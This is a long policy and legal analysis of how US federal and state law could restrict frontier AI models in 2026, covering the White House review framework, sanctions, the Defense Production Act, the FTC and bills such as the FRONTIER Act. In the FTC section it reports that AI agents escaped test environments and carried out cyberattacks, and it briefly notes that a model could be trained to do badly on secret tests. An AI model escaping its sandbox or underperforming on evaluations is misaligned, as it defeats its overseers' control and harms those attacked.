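Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users of their strongest cyber models themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was taking over this choice. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the report, cites two people familiar with the matter. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government must now approve both companies' partner lists. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

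Both accounts could be true. Officials might let a company release a model whenever it likes and still decide which hospitals and banks may have it early. The order gives the government a role in selecting partners, although the word "collaborate" suggests that the company also has a say. But if a model is never released beyond its early users, whoever chooses those users decides who can use the model at all.

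It is also unclear which part of the government chooses the partners. Quartz (2026), relaying CNBC, describes a new programme, Gold Eagle, as a central body with authority to decide which partners get new models. Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that the order directed the Treasury to form so that government and industry could share information about the software flaws they find. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it mainly as a way of coordinating repairs, with no power to order a company to fix anything. That matches the order, which gives the clearinghouse no part in choosing partners, so if CNBC's source is right, the White House has added that role.

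De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and says the list may be the most consequential part of the process. A bank with early access can repair its systems before its rivals can. Without published criteria, a bank left off the list cannot tell whether officials thought it less important, worried about its security, or were unaware of it. Foreign governments are in a similar position. Axios reported in July, in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), that the administration was blocking allies' access to the most powerful models.

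OpenAI could legally give a model to a partner that officials had rejected. But Anthropic made secret commitments to get its export control lifted. If one of them concerns access lists, the company would risk a new control by ignoring the government's choices.

### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said it was complete but would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the rules with staff from a larger group of companies. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, yet the official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*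 reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

Outsiders know about the framework from people briefed on the meeting, who told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. They said the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log everyone who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. A test of an early version may miss abilities that later training adds, but testing a nearly finished model means that the company learns of a problem when it is almost ready to sell the product.

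The framework leaves out open-weight models (see also Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). This may be partly because these models are still less capable than the best closed ones. A review would also do little about Chinese models, whose makers have no reason to volunteer. Still, the exemption is odd for a system meant to find problems before release, because a developer cannot fix or withdraw weights once they are published.

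According to Axios, the framework says that nothing in it restricts open models once they have been released. That does not seem to rule out the government reviewing an American company's weights before the company publishes them. The Daily Signal (2026) reported the next day that officials had told the companies they were considering whether to include open models.

Gao (2026), a Chinese-language article in the business outlet Yicai, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick jointly lead the reviews. Just before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how it assessed models and to call for clear rules in place of changing, improvised instructions.

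GPT-5.6 remains the best-documented case, and it came before the framework. Outsiders cannot easily tell which later models have been reviewed. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments days after the president signed the order. A company can announce that its model passed, but it is not required to.

### Is this licensing?

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. By that definition, Executive Order 14409 does not create one, because Heron's company could lawfully release the model without telling the federal government. People who say "de facto licensing" mean that a company cannot in practice release a frontier model until officials are satisfied. Whether they are right depends on what happens to a company that refuses.

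Anthropic is the nearest example, since the export control letter came within hours of the company's refusal to take Fable 5 offline. In July, the head of BIS suggested to Congress that other companies might face similar treatment if they did not follow the order's route. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the June letter as an implicit threat against every later frontier model. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together amount to one. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI began its preview, reaches the same conclusion, as does Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who told Gao that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk.

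According to Axios' source, OpenAI was already working with the government on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic lost its models. Defenders can argue, then, that fear of a similar letter does not explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. Altman described the discussions to CNBC as a "collaborative back and forth". The big developers also have reasons to want a review. An OpenAI executive told Politico that no lab should make these decisions alone, and Anthropic wants the government to have the legal power to block dangerous models.

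This is decent evidence that OpenAI wanted some kind of review, but weaker evidence that it freely chose this one. It had planned a general release until officials asked it to change course, and it made its objections public. (Whether pressure of this kind can itself violate the Constitution is a matter for a later section.)

Consent by the largest companies also does little to help their competitors. Just Security argues that an informal system may suit the companies with the best access to the White House, since they help design the rules and can present themselves as the government's trusted partners. Semafor reports concern that firms left out of the August briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. On the order's first day, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised it for rejecting mandatory licensing, but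 warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified tests could still turn into a gatekeeping system that favours established companies.

The defenders' best argument is for keeping the tests secret. If the questions were public, developers could train a model, deliberately or not, to do badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities American officials consider most dangerous. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. But export control rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy wants a similar public threshold for AI, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether the government will want to review the model.

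The comparison with encryption is imperfect because an engineer chooses the length of a key and knows it exactly, while nobody can be sure how well Heron hacks until somebody tests it. A public description of the threshold would therefore give a developer a rough warning at best. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the framework, because officials could publish the time limits, the possible outcomes and the criteria for choosing partners without revealing any test questions.

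De Mooy also proposes that developers should be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains its reasons in writing. The developer would also have a right to appeal. Licensing systems usually offer such protections, but Executive Order 14409 offers none of them. The disclaimer that keeps the review voluntary also makes it harder for a company to complain about how officials conduct the review, because officials have not legally denied the company anything.

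The critics therefore do not all want the same remedy. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it worries that officials could show favouritism, for example by secretly giving one political party early access before an election and refusing it to the other, though it offers no evidence that they have done so.

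The critics' description seems closer than the White House's to what happened with the most capable American models in the summer of 2026. Both companies whose models caused concern had to satisfy officials before they could sell them freely. But this evidence covers only two companies over a few unusual weeks, before the framework existed. It will become clearer which description is right when a company with a covered model declines a review and Commerce has to decide whether to send another letter.

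### How a voluntary review could become binding

The government could put pressure on developers without export controls, because it is also a large customer. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, compares the order with voluntary cybersecurity guidelines that the government published for companies in 2014. In 2017 President Trump required federal agencies to use them, and agencies that did so poorly risked trouble with their technology budgets. The guidelines then spread to contractors, and several states gave companies that followed them a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. They are still voluntary for most private companies.

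Officials could similarly buy only models that have completed a review. Heron's company could still refuse and sell to everyone else, so the review would be a condition of selling to the government, not a licence to release the model. The pressure on the company would depend on how much it wanted federal contracts. Liu also describes the failure of President Obama's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. It was aimed at companies across the economy, over which the government had no such leverage as a customer, and the proposal to make it law never found a sponsor in Congress.

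### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

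The accord got its first firm deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before they know what to check.

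These commitments concern how a company manages risk, whereas the June order concerns access to particular models. An auditor might find that a company's controls are poor, but the report would not by itself stop a release. The accord also carries no penalty. If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January, the White House can criticise it publicly, and officials may trust it less the next time they review a model. They would need statutory authority from Congress to fine the company or keep its model off the market.

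## Other federal powers: sanctions, secrecy, defense production and consumer protection

The White House accord carries no penalties, and the June export order had a doubtful legal basis. Officials who wanted to hold back Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, could also try half a dozen other federal powers. Congress wrote most of them with wars, embargoes or dishonest businesses in mind, and none clearly lets the government take a model off general sale because it is dangerous. Officials might use some of them for narrower purposes, such as cutting off one foreign laboratory. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has made companies delete models, though over misused data rather than hacking.

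### Sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block payments, trade and other dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then writes the rules and names the people and companies that Americans may not deal with.

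This power is broader than export control in one respect, because OFAC can forbid a service itself, whereas Commerce has to show that answering a foreign customer's question exports something. OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review. If OFAC sanctioned a laboratory in Shenzhen, Heron's company would have to close the laboratory's account, regardless of whether an answer releases technology.

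But IEEPA does not cover a purely American sale, so it could not take Heron away from users in Ohio. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of Commerce's is-informed letter. It could forbid companies to serve a particular country, but a president who wanted to cut off every foreign customer would have to explain what the Canadians had to do with the emergency. (The Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs under IEEPA, which a later section covers, also bears on how broadly courts will read the statute.)

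So far, officials have talked about sanctions mainly as a punishment for copying American models. On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of Chinese companies accused of distillation that "we have the ability to sanction them" (Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026)). The next day he repeated the warning on X and raised the possibility of using the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items (Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026)). The administration did not want to attack open-weight models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, defending "legitimate" distillation and objecting only to covert, large-scale copying.

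A bill would give the Treasury a firmer legal basis for sanctions. In April, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess these campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

Sanctions on Moonshot would stop American companies from paying it or selling to it. They would do much less to restrict Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can already download. If OFAC tried to forbid Americans to download the weights, it would face an exemption that Congress added to IEEPA in 1988.

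### The Berman Amendment

Representative Howard Berman proposed the exemption after officials seized books and magazines from countries under embargo. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict, even indirectly, the movement of "information or informational materials" into or out of the country, whatever their format. The law's examples, which are not exhaustive, include publications, films, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds.

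Courts have applied the amendment to software companies. In 2020, President Trump used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions at an early stage, finding that they probably violated the amendment because people use TikTok to share films, photographs and news. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings, not videos, but the amendment also forbids indirect regulation. President Biden withdrew the ban in 2021 before an appeals court ruled on the question.

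OFAC reads the amendment narrowly. Its Iran regulations, for example, protect only material "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and do not protect exports of software subject to the EAR. In a case about sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court, the Justice Department's lawyers distinguished "pure independent speech", which sanctions do not restrict, from services that mainly benefit a sanctioned person. Their brief, *Defendants’ Reply in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (Shumate, Haas et al., 2025), acknowledges that other courts have called OFAC's reading unduly narrow, but describes their opinions as "arguably poorly reasoned".

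Heron's weights fit the exemption in some ways. The weights file exists before anyone receives it, the company can send it on a disk or over the internet, and it contains, in compressed form, a good deal of what Heron learned from text. But people run the file rather than read it, and if every file that contained information were exempt, sanctions could hardly stop the sale of any software.

Whether the company has published the weights probably matters a lot. Published weights are outside the EAR, so OFAC's exclusion for software subject to the EAR does not apply to them, and posting a file for everyone resembles publishing a book. If the company instead emailed secret weights to a sanctioned laboratory, a court could more easily treat the transfer as an ordinary sale of a valuable product. The amendment also does not protect exports that the government controls on certain national security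 grounds, so the government would argue that a valid Commerce control on the weights removes the exemption.

**API access** is harder to fit under the exemption, because the customer is paying for the work of Heron's servers and never gets a copy of the model. OFAC would call this a service. Heron could cite the TikTok rulings and reply that customers open accounts only to get text, so banning the accounts indirectly bans the text. However, TikTok mostly passes on videos that its users have already made, whereas Heron generates new text for each request.

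The **outputs** look most like the books and films Congress had in mind, and Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit over the June order that Fable's answers were informational materials. On OFAC's reading, the exemption doesn't cover an answer that Heron has yet to write, just as it doesn't cover a report that a customer orders from a consultant. The reference to news wire feeds is a good argument against that reading, because a newspaper that subscribes to a wire service pays for stories nobody has written yet. OFAC could respond that a wire service sends the same stories to all its subscribers.

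Once Heron has written an answer, the customer can probably send it anywhere without violating sanctions. A working attack program is a harder case because it is also software.

An IEEPA order would therefore probably be strongest against the API accounts of named foreign organisations and weakest against weights that a company had already posted. The Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*), so OFAC's interpretation of the statute would count for less in court than it once did.

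### Foreign technology coming in

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, uses IEEPA against technology from abroad by declaring an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. Commerce can forbid Americans to buy, install or use technology from a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction if the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. In 2024, Commerce used these powers to ban sales of antivirus software by Kaspersky, a Russian company.

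Harvard Law Review concludes that this order would have been a poor legal basis for the June restrictions on Anthropic. The order targets imports, and officials must decide which particular countries or persons are adversaries. Neither part fits an American model supplied to a customer in France.

The order would be more useful against Kimi K3. Commerce could plausibly stop Moonshot from selling API access to American businesses because their data might end up in Beijing. But a company that downloads K3's weights and runs them on its own computers in the United States sends Moonshot no data, so officials would need a different reason to stop it, such as evidence that the model writes code with hidden weaknesses. The company would also invoke the Berman Amendment, which applies because the order takes its authority from IEEPA.

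### Orders to produce

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. When national defense requires it, the president can make a company fill government orders before others, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The act also lets the president demand information from industry.

President Biden used the DPA in Executive Order 14110 to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, how they protected their weights and what their safety tests found. This power would help a government learn what Heron can do before its release, but a company could release the model the day after filing its report. Critics argued that even the reporting duties stretched the statute, though Mark and Scher note that nobody had challenged the order in court by the time President Trump rescinded it.

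Mark and Scher argue that the Defense Production Act is a weak basis for restricting access because it is a tool for increasing supply. They think a generous reading might let the president require cloud companies to prioritize customers the government has vetted, or to refuse unvetted ones. Advanced chips might count as scarce materials, which the act forbids people to hoard, but model weights would not, because anyone who has them can copy them.

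The statute also lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and the government has no other reasonable way to meet its needs. An order giving the Pentagon priority access to Heron's servers might slow the service for other customers. But cutting them off because Heron is dangerous would be hard to justify, since that would not supply the Pentagon with anything.

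In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get more from Anthropic, not to stop its sales. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a meeting at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's chief executive to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein thought that whether the act gave the Pentagon this power depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the act's ambiguities helped both sides.

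Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress's purpose in passing the act was not to give officials "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The administration did not invoke the act in the end, according to a Lawfare podcast. President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a measure that a later section covers.

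The original DPA also let the president requisition property, which might have allowed the government to take a company's model weights. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Most of the remaining powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to extend them by five years. The service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists four sections that stay in force without renewal, but the powers to prioritise orders and to collect information are not among them. Congress had already let the act lapse for several weeks in late 2025. Anyone wanting to revive Biden's reporting duties under the DPA would therefore first have to check that Congress had renewed it.

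### Secret patents

If Heron's company finds a better way to train models, it might apply for a patent, and patents are public. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office first shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret for up to a year and can renew the order. An inventor who obeys can seek compensation, but violating the order can lead to prosecution and loss of the patent.

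The act covers private inventions that the government did not pay for. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had designed. The government withdrew the order within months, after Davida and his university protested.

A company can avoid this power by not applying for a patent. AI companies can protect their training methods as trade secrets, and they don't need a patent to sell access to a model. Even if Heron's company did receive a secrecy order for a training method, it could probably still sell Heron, because customers would not learn the method from the model's answers. The published weights might reveal a new architecture but would not usually reveal the training method.

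### Research that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium) and the use of that material to produce energy. The Act calls this information Restricted Data. It is "born secret", which means the Act applies without a patent application or a decision by an official. A physicist who works out a new bomb design at home, without government money or documents, has produced Restricted Data unless the government has declassified that information. Passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation is a crime.

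If Heron worked out a new nuclear bomb design for a user, the answer would arguably be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared. The government could demand that the company block such answers. It might also try to stop the company from publishing the model's weights, arguing that they contain Restricted Data if anyone could extract the design from them. The government once used the act to hold up a magazine article, in the *Progressive* case, which a later section covers. Of existing laws, the act comes closest to letting the government keep a model's weights secret because of the information they contain. But it covers only nuclear information, and the officials worried about Heron are concerned about hacking.

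Mark and Scher therefore examine whether Congress could copy this approach for AI research. Certain agencies would have the power to classify dangerous research methods, including those discovered by private companies, and anyone who published them would face penalties like those for publishing other classified information. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has this power now, so Congress would have to pass a new law. They would pair it with a licensing system for models, because keeping a training method secret does not stop a company from selling models it has already trained.

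The history of nuclear research includes a good example of what secrecy can achieve. In the years before the Manhattan Project, physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, voluntarily withheld results that might have helped Nazi Germany. One result showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

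AI research would be harder to keep secret than nuclear weapons research. Someone who learns how to build a nuclear bomb still needs material that is very difficult to get, but a rival AI company may already have the chips to use a new method. Mark and Scher accept that the barriers are lower for AI and that the internet makes secrecy harder to enforce. They cite Jack Teixeira's 2023 leak of classified documents about the war in Ukraine, which spread through Discord chat rooms.

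It would also be hard to define which research is secret. Nuclear weapons are a fairly distinct subject, but Anthropic's researchers found that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A law that classified the methods behind those improvements would cover much ordinary AI research. If Congress made such methods born secret, a graduate student could break the law by explaining a new idea to a colleague before any official had heard of it. A narrower law that required officials to classify each method separately would avoid this problem, but they might not classify a method until after someone had posted it.

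### Consumer protection

The FTC can act without a foreign threat or an emergency. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. If Heron's company advertised that its filters blocked all hacking requests, but knew that they often failed, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that harm.

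On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency had opened the inquiry that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

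Two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands ran to 50 pages for each company and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other, unnamed AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

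A subpoena only obtains evidence. To restrict Heron, the FTC would have to show that the company had broken the law, and the agency recently made that harder in a case about a much weaker AI tool. In 2024, under President Biden, the FTC accused Rytr, a writing service, of helping customers produce fake product reviews. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering AI tools that generate reviews. The FTC cancelled the ban in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

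The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that a company is responsible for helping others deceive people if it supplies deceptive material itself, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows (or has reason to know) that a particular customer will use its product to break the law. The complaint against Rytr established none of these. It alleged that some customers had generated thousands of reviews, but did not allege that anyone had published them. The order argues that the same theory would let the FTC take action against the makers of pencils and word processors.

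On this reasoning, the FTC could not ban Heron merely because a criminal might use it. It would have a better case if the company kept serving a customer after learning that the customer was using Heron to defraud people. But the natural remedy there would be to close that customer's account. The FTC would also have to weigh Heron's benefits, which are considerable if hospitals use it to repair their software. (The reasoning binds the agency less firmly than a court ruling would, and a later Commission could return to the broader approach.)

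The FTC has precedent for ordering a model's deletion. In its 2019 action over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, it ordered the deletion of algorithms derived even partly from data illegally collected from Facebook users. It imposed a similar requirement on Everalbum, a photo storage company, in 2021. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes former commissioner Rebecca Slaughter as saying that the agency may order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". CyberScoop describes a later settlement with an education technology company that had misused children's data, and reports that experts consider deletion effective because it damages a company's business and not just its finances.

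If Heron's company had trained it on data obtained by deceiving customers, the FTC could therefore try to make the company delete the weights. This would be the most complete withdrawal under any of these powers, and it would apply to Americans as well as foreigners. But the FTC would be acting because of how the company got the data, so it could seek deletion even if the model were harmless, and it could not use this remedy to remove a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained data.

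*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) argues that deleting a model often hurts innocent businesses that depend on it while leaving those to blame unharmed. This would be a serious problem for a frontier model with thousands of business customers. Deletion would also not remove copies of the weights that other people had already downloaded.

An order to withdraw Heron over its safety would require unusual facts. Suppose its agents kept breaking into customers' accounts, and the company knew, could not fix the problem and went on selling the product. The injuries to consumers might well outweigh the benefits, and the FTC could ask a federal court to stop the sales while the case continued. A company under investigation may also agree to a restriction that no court would have imposed, as Rytr did. A settlement could therefore change how a frontier model works, or who can use it, without any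 ruling on whether the FTC had the power to require the change.

### The powers side by side

The table includes export controls for comparison. "Private transfer" means giving the weights to a particular recipient.

| Power | Published weights | Private transfer | API access | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | No, once the weights are public without limits on sharing | Yes, if a list entry, letter or end-use rule applies | Disputed; BIS's cloud opinions count against it | Only answers that contain controlled technology |
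| IEEPA sanctions | Probably not, because of the Berman Amendment | Probably, for sanctioned recipients | Probably, for sanctioned customers | Disputed for new answers; probably not for existing ones |
| Executive Order 13873 | Doubtful, and only for foreign models | Possibly, for foreign models entering the United States | Probably, for services from a foreign adversary | Only by restricting the foreign service |
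| Defense Production Act, if in force | Reporting before release, but no clear power to stop it | Reporting, and perhaps supply to the government | Priority for government orders, but no general ban | No clear power |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Only if the weights disclose an invention under a secrecy order | Same limit | Generally no | Only if an answer discloses such an invention |
| Atomic Energy Act | Arguably, if the weights contain nuclear secrets | Same limit | Arguably, to prevent disclosure of nuclear secrets | Arguably, for nuclear secrets |
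| FTC Act | Can bind the company, but cannot recall copies | Only if the transfer is part of an unfair or deceptive practice | Yes, if the company's conduct is unfair or deceptive | Can require safeguards as a remedy for a violation |

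## Laws and bills written for frontier models in the United States, the European Union and China

Congress created most of the federal powers described so far before frontier models existed, but lawmakers have since written rules specifically for these models. California's and New York's rules require companies to disclose what they know about a model's dangers but don't let officials stop its release. European and Chinese regulators can stop a release, and some proposals in Congress would let federal officials do so too.

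### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, is too small, so suppose its company trains a successor called Osprey with 2 × 10^26. If the company has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases Osprey, it must publish a report on the model and its risk assessments. It must report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

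None of this lets California stop the release. If the report says that Osprey is very good at breaking into hospital computers, the company has met its duty to disclose and can sell the model. The sale would break the law, however, if the company's own framework said it would not release such a model. The company writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

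California's legislature had earlier passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and replaced most of the act's text with duties close to California's. The amended act applies from 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than California does, and sets up an office to oversee them.

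The case for the ban was that disclosure does little good if a company discloses a serious danger and then releases the model anyway. But the word "unreasonable" makes the ban hard to comply with, because a company would have to guess how a court would later weigh a model's benefits against a disaster that had not happened. Disclosure laws don't require that guess, which might lead a cautious company to hold back a useful model.

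Illinois has since passed a third law, SB 315. In September 2026 the legislators behind the three laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the leading AI companies to agree to an independently verified slowdown in developing more powerful models until safety research catches up (Sen. Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). They would have had less reason to ask if their own laws could have forced a slowdown.

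### The federal effort to displace state law

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning override them by passing a statute. An early attempt to stop states from regulating AI failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws by executive order. On 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with listed laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 continues to bind companies unless Congress overrides it or a court finds that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

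Members of Congress have tried both to strengthen the December order and to block it. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, published a draft that she described as putting the order into law, with "one federal rulebook for AI" (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). The draft would also place a duty of care on AI developers. About a week later, Democratic Senator Brian Schatz and five colleagues introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would forbid any federal spending on the order without replacing it (LegisLetter's *S. 4216*).

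Supporters of preemption argue that a company releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state's rules effectively apply to the whole country. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute about a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law could help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state rules, because a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing.

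This complaint is more persuasive for AI law in general than for frontier models. The state frontier laws are similar to one another, and two House members drafted a federal version in June whose main disclosure duties closely track them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company that complies in California has already done much of the work needed to comply in New York. A federal law would save it some duplicate reporting and protect it if a fourth state passed a much stricter law.

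### The Great American AI Act and Amodei's proposal

That federal version was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it on 4 June, two days after Executive Order 14409. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require risk frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Private "independent verification organizations", licensed by the government, would audit developers.

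In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that this could displace all three state frontier laws but would leave many others in place, such as rules on companion chatbots. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of its "aggressive auditing regime".

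The draft had no section on emergency orders to stop a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stronger government powers in an essay the same month. Rozenshtein quotes him as writing that the government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if a third-party assessment shows that it presents "unacceptable risks". Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

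Under this proposal, an outside assessor would examine Osprey before an official could block it, so the official would have to cite evidence that someone else had gathered. That would make it harder to punish a company for its politics, but only if the assessors were independent. Few organisations can test a frontier model without help from the company that built it. "Unacceptable" is also about as vague as "unreasonable", the word New York dropped, although an official would apply the standard before the release, so the company would not have to guess.

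Days later, Commerce sent Anthropic its letter. LawAI, a legal research group, argued that the response was hasty, relied on powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. It said Congress should urgently replace that response, even if the decision was justified.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July with four more sponsors, two from each party. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), now before the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, keeps most of the draft's disclosure and auditing duties and adds a power to stop a model.

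It sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must publish a framework and have an outsider audit its compliance each year. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation judges whether the company has reduced the risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

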